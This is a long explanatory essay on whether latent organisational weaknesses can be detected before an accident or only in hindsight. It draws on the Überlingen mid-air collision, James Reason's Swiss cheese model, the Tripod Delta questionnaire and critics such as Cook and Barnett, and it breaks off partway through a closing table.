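# Whether latent conditions can be identified before an accident or only in hindsight

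## What a latent condition is, and what it would mean to find one in advance

A latent condition is a weakness that exists in an organisation or technical system well before any accident and does no harm until something sets it off. It can be an understaffed night shift, an alarm that sounds too briefly for anyone to notice, or two rulebooks that contradict each other. The psychologist James Reason of the University of Manchester gave the idea its best-known form in a series of works from 1988 onwards, and it spread from nuclear power and aviation into medicine. Investigators of major accidents nearly always find latent conditions behind them. People in the field disagree about whether anyone can find these conditions beforehand and use them to tell a dangerous organisation from a safer one, or whether they stand out only once investigators know from an accident where to look.

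### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, compiled the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from flight recorders, radar data and interviews with the air traffic controller.

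That controller worked in Zurich, which handled this stretch of German airspace by agreement. Two controllers had the night shift. At about 21:15 (Universal Time) one of them went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, as Zurich controllers had done on quiet nights for years. The other now had to work two radar screens and two radio frequencies alone. Technicians were rearranging the airspace sectors that night, so the radar system was running in a reduced "fallback" mode. In this mode the screens did not show the visual warning that two aircraft were about to come too close, and the controller did not know the warning was missing. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup system had a fault.

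By 21:30 both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, 64 nautical miles apart, on tracks that crossed at right angles. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, and the Zurich controller spent the next minutes trying to telephone the airport there. In Karlsruhe, where the warning system was working, controllers saw the conflict and tried eleven times to ring Zurich, but never got through. At 21:34:49, a minute later than safe separation required, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend.

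TCAS is an onboard system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals and issues coordinated commands to the two crews when a collision is near. Seven seconds after the controller began to speak, it instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing's captain complied, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at 21:35:32.

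### Sorting the causes

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a controller, and its effect is immediate. A latent condition (Reason's term in 1990 was "latent failure") comes from a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time. Its defining feature is that it was "present within the system well before the onset of a recognizable accident sequence". Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to create one.

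A defence is any barrier, check or safeguard meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. A trigger is the local event or circumstance that turns a latent condition into part of an accident. It may be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of affairs. One of Reason's examples of a trigger is the cold on the night before the space shuttle Challenger took off.

The BFU used headings of its own, "immediate causes" and "systemic causes", but its findings sort fairly well into Reason's terms.

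| Finding at Überlingen | Kind | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| One controller worked alone at night while the other rested | Latent condition | Managers had tolerated the practice for years |
| Rules disagreed on whether TCAS or the controller took priority | Latent condition | The contradictions stood in documents already in force |
| Controllers had no regular training in fallback mode | Latent condition | The gap lay in the training programme |
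| The audible conflict alarm sounded once and needed no acknowledgement | Latent condition | Designers had built it that way |
| The radar was in fallback mode and the main telephones were off | Trigger | This was an unusual state, confined to the night's work |
| A delayed Airbus needed attention | Trigger | It was a chance event of that evening |
| The controller noticed the conflict too late | Active failure | Separation broke down at once |
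| The Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS command | Active failure | It put both aircraft on the same downward path |

The faulty backup telephone is harder to classify. It was a trigger if the fault appeared that evening, but a latent condition if the fault had gone unnoticed for a month. Reason's definition depends on the words "well before", and he didn't specify how many hours or months they mean. This matters little for explaining an accident, but it matters more for inspecting a system in advance, because an inspector has almost no time to find a weakness that exists for only two hours.

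### The Swiss cheese picture

Most people know the theory from a drawing of Swiss cheese. In *Human error*, a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason compared a system's defences to slices of the cheese standing one behind another. Each slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice rarely does damage because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through them all.

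Active failures and latent conditions both make holes in a system's defences. According to Reason, latent conditions create working conditions that provoke errors, such as fatigue or time pressure, and also leave long-lasting gaps in the defences themselves. Having a controller work alone at Zurich did both, because it raised his workload and removed the colleague who might have caught his mistake.

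The defences at Überlingen were the planning of the technical work, the second controller, the visual warning, the telephone line from Karlsruhe, the audible alarm and finally TCAS. Several of the gaps in these defences were but-for causes, meaning the accident would not have happened without them. The BFU calculated that the visual warning, had it been available, would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision and left the controller ample time to act.

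*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, collects objections from its many critics. One of them, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, bears directly on prediction. She complained that the model treats the barriers as independent of one another, with some randomness in whether the holes line up. At Überlingen they were not independent. A single maintenance job disabled both the visual warning and the main telephones, on a night when staffing practice had already removed the second controller. The BFU also judged that the controller's late instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened, so one defence undid another. Someone inspecting the Zurich centre in June 2002 could have listed each hole correctly and still missed the danger, unless they had also asked which defences would fail together.

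Even regular users read the drawing in different ways. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed it to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

### From incubation to latent conditions

The idea that disasters develop over a long period predates the Swiss cheese model. The sociologist Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, distracting side issues and ignored complaints from outsiders. In his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, he called the build-up to a disaster "incubation". According to *Disaster Incubation*, a short essay on the term, the accumulating factors need not be hidden, since people may know about them but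 neglect them or regard them with fatalism.

Larouzee and Le Coze think it possible that Reason took the notion of latent conditions from Turner. Reason had studied medicine for two years before turning to psychology, and he compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", which a body carries without illness until they combine with stress or a toxin. The idea of layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer used to designing plants with several independent safeguards. In 1987, on a napkin in a pub, Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s.

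Reason first used the terms "latent errors" and "latent failures", but by 1997 he had switched to "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error. Reason wrote in the 2000 article that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

TCAS is a good example. American regulators made it compulsory for larger airliners from the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses, and European states followed from 2000. That decision seems reasonable, but it gave pilots a second source of instructions, and the people who wrote the rules had not made clear which one pilots should follow if the two conflicted. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also forbade any manoeuvre against a TCAS command.

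The new name covers weaknesses left by good decisions as well as bad ones, which makes the search harder. An inspector can't look only for bad decisions, but also has to work out how reasonable decisions will interact, including some that nobody has made yet.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says the danger at Zurich "was there all along" could mean that the weakness existed, that someone could have seen it, that it made accidents more likely, or that it was going to cause this accident. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the dispute arises because people prove one claim and then conclude another.

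It is easiest to establish that the weakness existed, and an accident report can do this. Nobody doubts, for example, that Zurich controllers had worked alone at night for years.

Whether someone could have seen it is harder to answer, because people can know a fact without recognising it as a danger. The managers knew about the single-controller nights. They also had something close to a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft come too close together. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudgement and noted that the lack of a second controller had made things worse. The company treated the event as isolated. It held an unrecorded half-hour discussion with him and added a distance scale to the radar screens. An independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety problems arising from breaches of the rules. The BFU drew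 a parallel between the two events and identified a systemic weakness, but its investigators were writing after the collision and knew which feature of the earlier incident to pick out.

Other weaknesses at Zurich were less likely to be noticed. Nobody told the company's risk assessment unit about the planned technical work, so the unit did not assess it. Anyone who compared the documents side by side could have seen the contradictions about TCAS, but they would have had to think of the situation in which the contradictions mattered, when a controller and TCAS give opposite orders within seconds of each other.

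The claim that single-controller nights made accidents more likely is a general prediction about a kind of accident in a kind of system. The mechanism is plausible, since a person working alone has nobody to catch a slip. But evidence for the claim would have to come from comparing centres or nights that had one controller with those that had two, including all those without an accident. An investigation of one collision cannot provide that comparison.

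Someone who makes a specific prediction says which accident will happen, where or when. To foresee the Überlingen collision, someone would have had to foresee the late Airbus, the telephone fault, the nearly simultaneous orders from the controller and TCAS, and the choice each crew would make. The BFU concluded that once both aircraft had begun to descend, "the outcome was left to chance".

A general prediction can be correct and useful even if every specific prediction drawn from it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a centre with two controllers at night has 1 chance in 100,000 of a collision in any year, and that leaving one of them alone raises this to 10 in 100,000. A sensible regulator would forbid a practice that makes a collision ten times as likely, yet anyone who predicted a collision there next year would be wrong 99,990 times in 100,000. Critics therefore can't refute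 the general prediction by pointing out that nobody knows where the next disaster will strike, and defenders can't establish it by listing the weaknesses found after the last one.

### The test Reason set in 1990

Reason did not try to predict specific accidents, because he thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers, though people could and should anticipate some. But he thought investigators could assess latent conditions in advance, "given adequate access and system knowledge". He wrote that all systems have some latent conditions, and predicted that the more a system has, the greater the chance that some of them will combine with the triggers needed to complete an accident. He concluded that safety specialists should spend more of their effort on finding latent conditions and less on preventing individual slips.

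Reason's figures supported only part of this. They came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. By his reckoning, the plants' operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and organisations. This is decent evidence that weaknesses created far from the control room contribute to such events. But every report concerned an event that had already happened, so the figures could not show whether plants with more of these weaknesses had more events.

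A decade later he wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs", but he cited no study for the point. In a 2006 passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Reason and his co-authors called the Swiss cheese model "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and added that nobody had meant it as a scientific model of that sort. The model is irrefutable because any accident can be described as holes lining up.

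The pathogen idea of 1990 was more open to refutation, because Reason said what would refute it. He called it "far from being a workable theory" and compared it with accident proneness, an older theory that some people have more than their share of accidents because of their personality. That theory collapsed when researchers found that the group of people having many accidents kept changing, and when they failed to find an accident-prone personality. Reason wrote that the pathogen idea would fail too if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, in relation to a particular accident in a particular system.

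To avoid that fate, researchers would have to find general indicators of a system's ill health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count in a patient, and show that they are clearly connected to the liability to accidents across a wide range of complex systems and many kinds of accident. Reason was already involved in one attempt to build such indicators, the Shell-funded Tripod project. He could also cite Kjellén's 1983 finding that, among companies matched on other variables, the quality of the safety information system was second only to senior managers' concern for safety in distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones. That is the right kind of connection, but it came from sorting companies into safe and unsafe, which is easier than scoring them first and waiting to see which have accidents.

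## The case that latent conditions can be measured before an accident

The Tripod project began in the second half of the 1980s, when the oil company Shell hired Willem Wagenaar of Leiden University's safety group and Wagenaar invited Reason to join him. Larouzee and Le Coze also name Patrick Hudson and Jop Groeneweg as team members. Groeneweg did the fieldwork for a doctoral thesis, which appeared in 1992. The team's questionnaire became known as Tripod Delta.

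These four made the strongest case that people can measure latent conditions before an accident. They thought that an organisation's weaknesses fall into a few types, that its staff encounter the symptoms in their ordinary work, and that those symptoms can be scored by asking staff the right questions.

### Reason's five assumptions

In 1990 Reason drew five assumptions from his pathogen comparison. He held that accidents become more likely as latent conditions accumulate, and that people with access and knowledge can assess these conditions even though they can't foresee every trigger. He therefore thought safety specialists should concentrate on finding them. He also assumed that people in higher positions have more opportunity to create latent conditions, and that systems contain more of them if they are complex, opaque and tightly coupled (so that trouble in one part quickly reaches others).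 An accident in a simpler system probably requires fewer latent conditions, because the system has fewer defences.

Counting the possible combinations makes it more plausible that a system with more weaknesses is more likely to have an accident. If an accident needs three weaknesses to coincide, a system with ten weaknesses has 120 possible sets of three, and a system with twenty has 1,140. Most of these combinations are harmless, and nobody knows which ones aren't. But the opportunities for an accident grow much faster than the number of weaknesses, so an organisation can gain a lot by removing a few weaknesses without knowing how they would have combined.

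A count of latent conditions is useful only for comparing similar systems, because five weaknesses might be few for a nuclear plant but many for a simpler system such as a ferry.

The case rests mainly on how long latent conditions last. An inspector visiting Zurich in almost any month for years before the collision could have learned that controllers worked alone at night. Reason's 1988 claim was stronger than his later one. As Larouzee and Le Coze summarise it, people can detect latent conditions in advance, whereas active errors are hard to predict and often come to light only afterwards. In 1990 he added the two provisos about access and knowledge, which are hard to meet. An outside auditor may lack both, and senior managers have access but may not know how people actually do the work, so the Tripod team asked the staff.

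### Types and tokens

Nobody could list every latent condition in a refinery. Hudson suggested a way around this problem by applying the distinction between types and tokens to accidents. A type is a general kind of thing, and a token is a single instance of it. For example, the letter "e" is one type with many tokens on this page.

Reason's example of a type was deficient training, which can leave workers overloaded, hurried, unaware of hazards or ignorant of how the system works. Each of these states can lead to a huge variety of unsafe acts, most of them unforeseeable and some "quite bizarre". A company that writes a new rule after each unsafe act is therefore always responding to the previous one. Reason called this "tokenism". Correcting the training instead could in principle prevent a large class of unsafe acts at once, including many that nobody had thought of. *Patient safety in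 the operating room*, a study of a hospital safety programme, rests on the same hope that staff can deal with whole classes of problems by correcting the underlying weaknesses.

Types are attractive for prediction because an inspector can find one without knowing which tokens it will produce. But Reason also described the links between types and tokens as many-to-many, so correcting one type may not eliminate a given token. Time pressure, for instance, can result from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures, inappropriate training or maintenance failures. A company that improves its training may still have hurried workers because its schedules are bad.

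### The eleven general failure types

*Hazard Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, describes the Tripod questionnaire in detail and explains why the team concentrated on the working environment. It rates six ways of getting people to behave safely, drawing on a 1992 paper by Wagenaar. Instructions cost little, but their effect fades once the work becomes routine. Punishment doesn't prevent slips, because people don't choose to make them. Only changing the working environment is rated "good", with a high cost and a high long-term effect. The ratings are judgements, and the article gives no data for them.

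The team sorted the weaknesses of a working environment into eleven general failure types. The examples below apply their categories to the Überlingen collision.

| General failure type | What is poor or missing | Example from Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design of a plant or a piece of equipment | The audible alarm sounded only once |
| Hardware | The condition or availability of equipment | The backup telephone had a fault |
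| Procedures | Useful, available and clear instructions | Rules disagreed about TCAS |
| Error-enforcing conditions | Surroundings in which people can work without undue risk of mistakes | One controller worked two screens |
| Housekeeping | Order in the workplace | None obvious |
| Training | Adequate training or experience | Controllers had no regular practice in fallback mode |
| Incompatible goals | Protection of safety against deadlines and budgets | None obvious |
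| Communication | Contact between departments or employees | Nobody told the risk assessment unit about the work |
| Organisation | The running of the project or company | Managers tolerated single-controller nights |
| Maintenance management | Sound procedures for maintenance | Technicians disabled several safeguards in one night |
| Defences | Protection once something has gone wrong | The screens showed no visual warning |

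Nine of the eleven types have an obvious example. This is only weak evidence that the list includes the right types, because the categories are broad and an analyst who already knows what happened can easily find examples for them. The types also overlap. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes maintenance management as a combination of elements from the other types, but lists it separately because maintenance is involved in so many accidents. Defences are also an exception, because they do not cause the disturbance to an operation and matter only after it has occurred.

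### How Tripod Delta produces a score

Staff answer 20 yes-or-no questions for each type, or 220 in total. Most questions concern specific recent events. For communication, for example, staff say whether they have turned up in the past four weeks for a meeting that did not take place, or received a new policy more than a month after it came into force. For error-enforcing conditions, they might say whether people have worked for 24 hours without a break.

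The team treated a cancelled meeting, harmless in itself, as a symptom, on the theory that an organisation that fails to tell people about a change of meeting may also fail to tell them about a change to a valve. A plant may go twenty years without an explosion, but symptoms such as cancelled meetings and outdated procedures turn up every month, so an analyst can compare plants without waiting for a disaster.

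The analysts draw the questions semi-randomly from a database of several hundred, balance them for difficulty and avoid repeating any in the next survey. Staff answer anonymously but have to explain their answers. For example, someone who reports working with an outdated procedure has to say which one it was and when it applied. The explanation makes the answer more reliable and gives managers a specific problem to correct.

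An analyst scores each person's answers by dividing the number of desirable ones by the number of questions answered yes or no, leaving out "don't know" and "not applicable". Someone who gives 12 desirable answers out of 18 scores 67%. The analyst then averages the scores of several people and compares the average with those of similar organisations. On the ILO Encyclopaedia's sample scale for communication, which dates from May 1995, 67% falls between the 70th and 85th percentiles.

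The same scale shows how ordinary these weaknesses are. An organisation with only half its answers in the desirable direction scores about average. The sample questions had gone to employees of more than 250 organisations in Western Europe, none of them chosen because of an accident, so the scores have a base rate, which the findings of an accident investigation usually lack. However, the scores are only relative, so a company can be the best in its industry and still be dangerous.

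Some of the preferred answers are surprising. A suggestion box counts against an organisation, while places too noisy for people to understand each other count in its favour, though the answer about noise may be a misprint. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, extensive tests have confirmed that every question in the database is a valid indicator of its failure type. But only a prospective study can show whether organisations with low scores go on to have more accidents.

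### What managers do with the profile

The eleven percentiles form a bar chart, the organisation's safety profile. The ILO Encyclopaedia compares two invented companies. One has excellent equipment, tidy premises and every safety device in place, but scores below average on procedures, incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions. The other scores exactly average on everything. Tripod theory predicts that the first company is more dangerous because its people are more likely to make errors, though a visitor would probably think it safer. If accident records confirmed this bold, general prediction, that would be good evidence for the theory.

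Managers are supposed to spend first on the types with the lowest scores, using staff explanations to decide what to change. They should not take the money from the types with high scores, since past spending has probably kept those scores high. Later surveys with new questions show whether the low-scoring types have improved.

Investigators can use the same eleven types to classify the factors behind accidents, but the ILO Encyclopaedia warns against relying on one case. In its example, housekeeping looks like a major problem in the first of four similar accidents but a minor one when the analyst combines all four. The Encyclopaedia recommends combining about ten before making expensive changes. A company would have to suffer ten similar accidents to get that information, which is a good argument for the questionnaire.

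None of this helps if managers ignore the results. Reason borrowed Ron Westrum's classification of how organisations respond to safety information. Some deny the problem by punishing the people who report it or disputing what they saw. Others repair it only locally. The most effective ones treat it as a sign of a wider problem and reform the whole system. By this standard, the Zurich managers' response to the 2001 incident was only a repair.

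### Later tools of the same kind

Similar tools followed in other industries, including REVIEW for railways and MESH for aircraft maintenance. Like Tripod, they assess a fixed list of organisational and workplace problems at regular intervals, with the aim of finding them before an accident.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority later commissioned another questionnaire for aircraft maintenance, described in its *Safety Health of Aviation Maintenance Engineering* (2003). A consultancy called HSEC developed the questionnaire and scored 19 underlying issues, such as fatigue, planning and commercial pressure. Maintenance staff also reported which problems had led them or a colleague into a mistake or confusion, or had otherwise affected an aircraft's airworthiness. HSEC tried the questionnaire at two organisations, revised it and then used it at four more to set a benchmark for later surveys.

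HSEC had considered using accident and incident figures but rejected them because there would be too few events, the numbers would depend on how willingly people reported incidents, and nobody could separate luck from good management. These are sensible reasons for using a questionnaire, but they also make the questionnaire hard to check. If accidents are too rare and too dependent on luck to show which companies are safe, they will rarely show whether companies with good scores are safer.

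Van Schoten, Baines and colleagues, including Groeneweg, also examined the precision of such a tool in *The ecometric properties of a measurement instrument for prospective risk analysis* (2014). They adapted a short form of Tripod Delta for Dutch hospitals. Their version had 75 items on five of the failure types (procedures, training, communication, incompatible goals and organisation), and 626 staff in thirteen departments completed it.

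The items for each type were consistent with one another when the researchers compared individuals. Differences between departments accounted for only 3.7% to 8.5% of the variation in the answers, depending on the type. With data from two hospitals, the researchers couldn't determine whether the departments were alike or the questionnaire was too blunt to tell them apart. They calculated that a reliable comparison would take about 40 respondents per department for most types and 75 for incompatible goals, which is more than most hospital departments can supply. They still judged the tool useful for assessing risks in hospitals, but advised caution in using it to rank departments, which a forecaster would need to do.

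### Adding up weak signals

A bad score for training is weak evidence that an accident is coming, so the case for prediction depends on combining many weak signals. Statisticians measure the strength of a signal by its likelihood ratio, which here is the share of plants with the signal among those that will have a serious accident next year, divided by the share among those that won't. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second score badly on training, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

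Suppose also that 1 plant in 100 has a serious accident in a year, so the odds for any plant start at 1 to 99. One bad score raises the odds to 1.5 to 99, a chance of about 1.5%, which is hardly worth a manager's attention. But if a plant scores badly on all eleven types, and the eleven signals are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios. Multiplying eleven ratios of 1.5 gives about 86, which raises the odds to about 86 to 99 and the chance of an accident to about 47%.

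On these figures, however, only about 1 in 275 of the plants heading for an accident would score badly on all eleven types. A typical one would score badly on six or seven, and each good score would divide the odds of an accident by 1.5. Seven bad scores and four good ones give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and a 3.3% chance of an accident. That is more than three times the starting risk, which is useful to a regulator deciding which plants to inspect first, but it is far below 47%.

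Correlation reduces the figure further. If the same weak management produces both poor training and poor procedures, an analyst who has seen the training score learns little from the procedures score. Van Schoten's team found that the correlations between their five types across departments ranged from 0.29 to 0.83 and averaged 0.68 (0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement).

If the scores follow bell curves, every signal is equally strong, and every pair has the same correlation *r* among both the safe and the dangerous plants, eleven signals are worth 11 / (1 + 10*r*) independent ones. The table applies this formula to a plant whose eleven scores are all equally bad, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own.

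| Correlation between scores | Equivalent number of independent signals | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of an accident, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 86 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the effect. At the hospitals' average correlation, eleven bad scores provide little more evidence than one. The hospital figure is only a rough guide to other industries, because it comes from five types and thirteen departments. The same people answered all the questions, so low morale in a department might have lowered all its scores.

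Defenders of Tripod can reasonably reply that if the eleven scores move together, they may all reflect one underlying condition, such as the general quality of management. Their average would then measure that condition better than any single score, and if the condition strongly affects safety, the average could have a likelihood ratio well above 1.5. In that case the profile would work as a single measure of the organisation's health, but it would be a poorer guide to which of the eleven types needed attention.

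### How much the scores should predict

Reason later put the claim modestly. In *In Search of Safety*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he imagined organisations in the same industry spread along a scale from vulnerable to resistant, with most near the middle. He compared a vulnerable organisation to an egg balanced on an upturned bowl, and a resistant one to an egg inside a bowl. If the tray holding the bowls tilts far enough, the egg inside can still break, and the egg on top may survive for a while if the tray tilts only a little.

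He expected an organisation's place on this scale to be related to the number of accidents it has in a given period, but thought the relationship was likely to be "a very tenuous one". Managers do not control all the conditions that produce accidents, and chance also plays a part. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are very rare, he thought that whether an organisation has had one reveals very little about its position. He also did not believe that any single measure could capture an organisation's safety health, so assessors have to sample a few indicators from a much larger number.

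On this view, managers can use poor scores to make a weak general prediction about accidents, but not to predict when or where one will happen. Reason recommended that managers treat the regular checks as a long-term fitness programme, and keep improving design, maintenance, planning and procedures instead of trying to lower the accident count. Such a programme can be worthwhile even if the scores are only loosely linked to accidents, but there has to be some link. Because a bad organisation can avoid accidents by luck for years, only a comparison of many organisations over a long period can show that link.

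## The case that latent conditions stand out only after an accident

Most critics of Reason's theory accept that weaknesses such as having only one controller on duty at night exist and contribute to accidents. But they argue that investigators could find equally serious weaknesses in organisations that have no accident, and that only the accident shows which weaknesses mattered. If they are right, an inspector who lists an organisation's latent conditions learns little about how dangerous it is, and the theory fails the test Reason set for it in 1990.

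### Weaknesses that every organisation has

Reason conceded much of the critics' starting point. In the *British Medical Journal* he called latent conditions "inevitable", and a decade earlier he had written that even in the best-run organisations a significant number of influential decisions will later prove mistaken. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker wrote that the idea of latent failures implies that no system is basically safe, because all have hidden vulnerabilities, however well people design and build them.

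An inspector who looks for latent conditions will always find some, so finding them is a poor warning of an accident. Similarly, a doctor who finds bacteria in a patient still doesn't know whether the patient is ill, because every healthy person carries bacteria.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows how hard it can be to identify a latent condition before an accident. *Searching for the Root Causes of Maritime Casualties* (Barnett, 2005) describes the ship's voyage from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995. About an hour after departure, the satellite navigation receiver lost its signal, probably because of a loose cable, and began estimating the ship's position without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change, and none of the officers noticed it during the next 34 hours. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles off course.

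The American investigators blamed several things, including the officers' excessive reliance on automation, the company's failure to train them properly and flaws in the design of the bridge system. Barnett adds that the officers had gradually come to accept fixing their position from only a few sources of information. An inspector could have noticed that habit a month before the grounding. But officers on many other ships presumably trusted their receivers too and reached port. The investigators could explain the grounding without counting those ships, but an inspector would need the count to know how much the habit mattered.

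### How an accident arranges the past

Barnett thinks that after an accident, people interpret earlier events only by how they bear on it and lose sight of everything else that was happening at the time. Working back from an effect to its cause is also harder than working out what a known cause will do, because the effect has many possible causes.

Barnett illustrates this with a story the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis told in 1959. A man quarrels with his wife, drinks four highballs at a bar and goes for a drive at night, on smooth tyres and a thin layer of snow. He takes a badly banked curve too fast, a front tyre blows out and the car leaves the road. Chapanis expected a coroner, a police officer, a minister, a psychiatrist and a highway engineer to find different causes.

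Each event in the story may well be a but-for cause, but some would have been much better warnings than others. Couples often quarrel and hardly ever wreck a car as a result, whereas drinking before driving is plainly dangerous. People can't learn this difference from the story alone. They know it because they know something about other couples who quarreled and other drivers who drank.

W. T. Singleton went further in *Ergonomics* in 1973, arguing in a passage quoted by Barnett that almost any accident could be traced "with equal validity" to inadequate design, training or instructions, among other things. All three are among Tripod's eleven general failure types. If Singleton was right, an investigator using the Tripod list will find poor training behind most accidents, mainly because the category is flexible enough to fit them.

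The number of latent conditions in a report also depends on how hard the investigators looked. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason noted that deeper investigations focus more on latent factors. Published tallies differ widely. In the nuclear industry reports that Reason used in 1990, plant operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes. Barnett cites a review by Uchida of 173 Japanese records of accidents involving ships' engines, which attributed 45% of the accidents to rule violations on board and 7.5% to organisational failures ashore. Ships differ from nuclear plants, and one tally counts causes while the other counts accidents, but part of the gap probably comes from the categories the analysts used and the point at which investigators stopped looking for further causes.

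Reason came to share some of this worry. In a 1997 book he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards tracing accidents to contributions remote from them in time and place. Young, Shorrock and colleagues also warned, in a 2004 conference paper quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, that an investigation based on Reason's model could turn into a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", when the main factor in some cases might have been ordinary human error. This criticism concerns how investigators use the theory, and a careful investigator could accept it without giving up the theory.

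Erik Hollnagel criticized the Swiss cheese model itself, arguing that its drawing of an arrow running through the holes presents an accident as a linear combination of latent conditions and unsafe acts. He contrasted it with systemic models, in which causes and effects act on one another. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Reason's model is systemic too, since it includes senior decision-makers as well as frontline staff. They also suspect that some critics had rival models to sell, as Reason did. Whatever the critics' motives, the drawing is hard to use for prediction because nobody can draw the arrow until an accident has fixed where it ends. Before then, the same holes lie on a huge number of possible paths, most of which don't lead to an accident.

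### Flaws that change and combine

The physician Richard Cook's short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* gives the best-known account of why the paths to an accident are hard to foresee. He argued that complex systems always run with several flaws in them. Staff regard each flaw as minor because none is enough to cause an accident alone. The system keeps working because it has spare capacity and because people find ways to make it work. New technology, reorganisation and even attempts to remove flaws keep changing which flaws are present.

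Cook extended the argument to warnings. Reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier "proto-accidents" that almost ended in catastrophe, and reviewers often say that people should have recognised the danger from the state of the system. Cook thought this was usually naive, because complex systems are always in a degraded state. On Cook's view, nobody can judge whether the incident at Zurich in May 2001 was as clear a warning of the Überlingen collision as it looks unless they know how many similar incidents led to no accident.

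The number of possible combinations of flaws grows rapidly as flaws accumulate. This supports Reason's claim about accumulating weaknesses, but his opponents can also use it, because nobody can examine every combination. A system with 100 flaws has 161,700 possible sets of three, and an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about 27,000 hours, or some sixteen working years. The same system has 3.9 million possible sets of four.

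The analyst's list would also go out of date. If ten new flaws replace ten old ones, 44,220 of the sets of three are new. Once half of the original flaws are gone, a given set of three has only about a 12% chance of being intact. This helps explain why Cook considered an identical accident extremely unlikely and expected little from remedies aimed at the previous accident.

Cook observed that people often adopt new technology to reduce frequent, minor failures, but that it may introduce rare, serious ones. Because the serious failures are rare, people may change the system several more times before the first accident, and by then it is difficult to see what the technology contributed.

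Cook reasoned from general principles and gave no measurements of how quickly flaws change. Some flaws last for years, like Zurich's practice of having a single controller on duty at night. Removing any one of the 100 flaws also eliminates 4,851 possible combinations of three, whether or not anyone knows which of those combinations were dangerous. The calculation is a strong argument against predicting which combination will cause the next accident, but a much weaker one against the idea that fewer flaws make a system safer.

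### How little a common flaw reveals

A flaw that contributes to accidents may still be nearly useless for predicting which organisations will have one. Imagine 100,000 similar organisations, of which 100 will have a serious accident next year, an average risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that training is poor in 95% of the organisations that will have an accident and in 85% of the others. These figures are invented, but we would expect figures like them if nearly every organisation has the flaw.

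Poor training would then exist in 95 organisations that will have an accident and 84,915 that won't. An inspector who finds it in one organisation should raise the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to 95 in 85,010, or about 1.1 in 1,000. Investigators would find poor training behind 95 of the year's 100 accidents and might wonder how anyone had missed it. It would not have stood out beforehand, because it was just as visible in tens of thousands of organisations that had no accident.

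Even a fairly accurate checklist would produce mostly false alarms, because accidents are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 organisations will have an accident, and the checklist correctly classifies 90% of those that will and 90% of those that won't. It would flag 90 of the 100, but also 9,990 organisations that won't have an accident, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, it would have to clear about 99.9% of the organisations that won't have an accident.

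The managers of a flagged organisation would find such a checklist hard to believe. Their risk of an accident next year would be about 0.9%, and if it stayed at that level, they would have a 91% chance of going ten years without one. After ten alarms and no accidents, most managers would probably ignore the checklist, even though its estimate of their risk was correct.

### The comparison missing from accident reports

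The training example depends on the 85% figure, which accident investigators don't collect. They can work out how many of the organisations that had accidents had a particular flaw. To find out whether the flaw is connected with accidents, someone also has to find out how common it is among organisations that didn't have accidents.

The table shows how much this matters. In every row, 95% of the organisations that have an accident have the flaw, and the average risk is 1 in 1,000. Only the share of accident-free organisations with the flaw changes.

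| Accident-free organisations with the flaw | Yearly risk with the flaw, per 1,000 | Yearly risk without it, per 1,000 | Risk with the flaw compared with risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 | 0.06 | 169 times as high |
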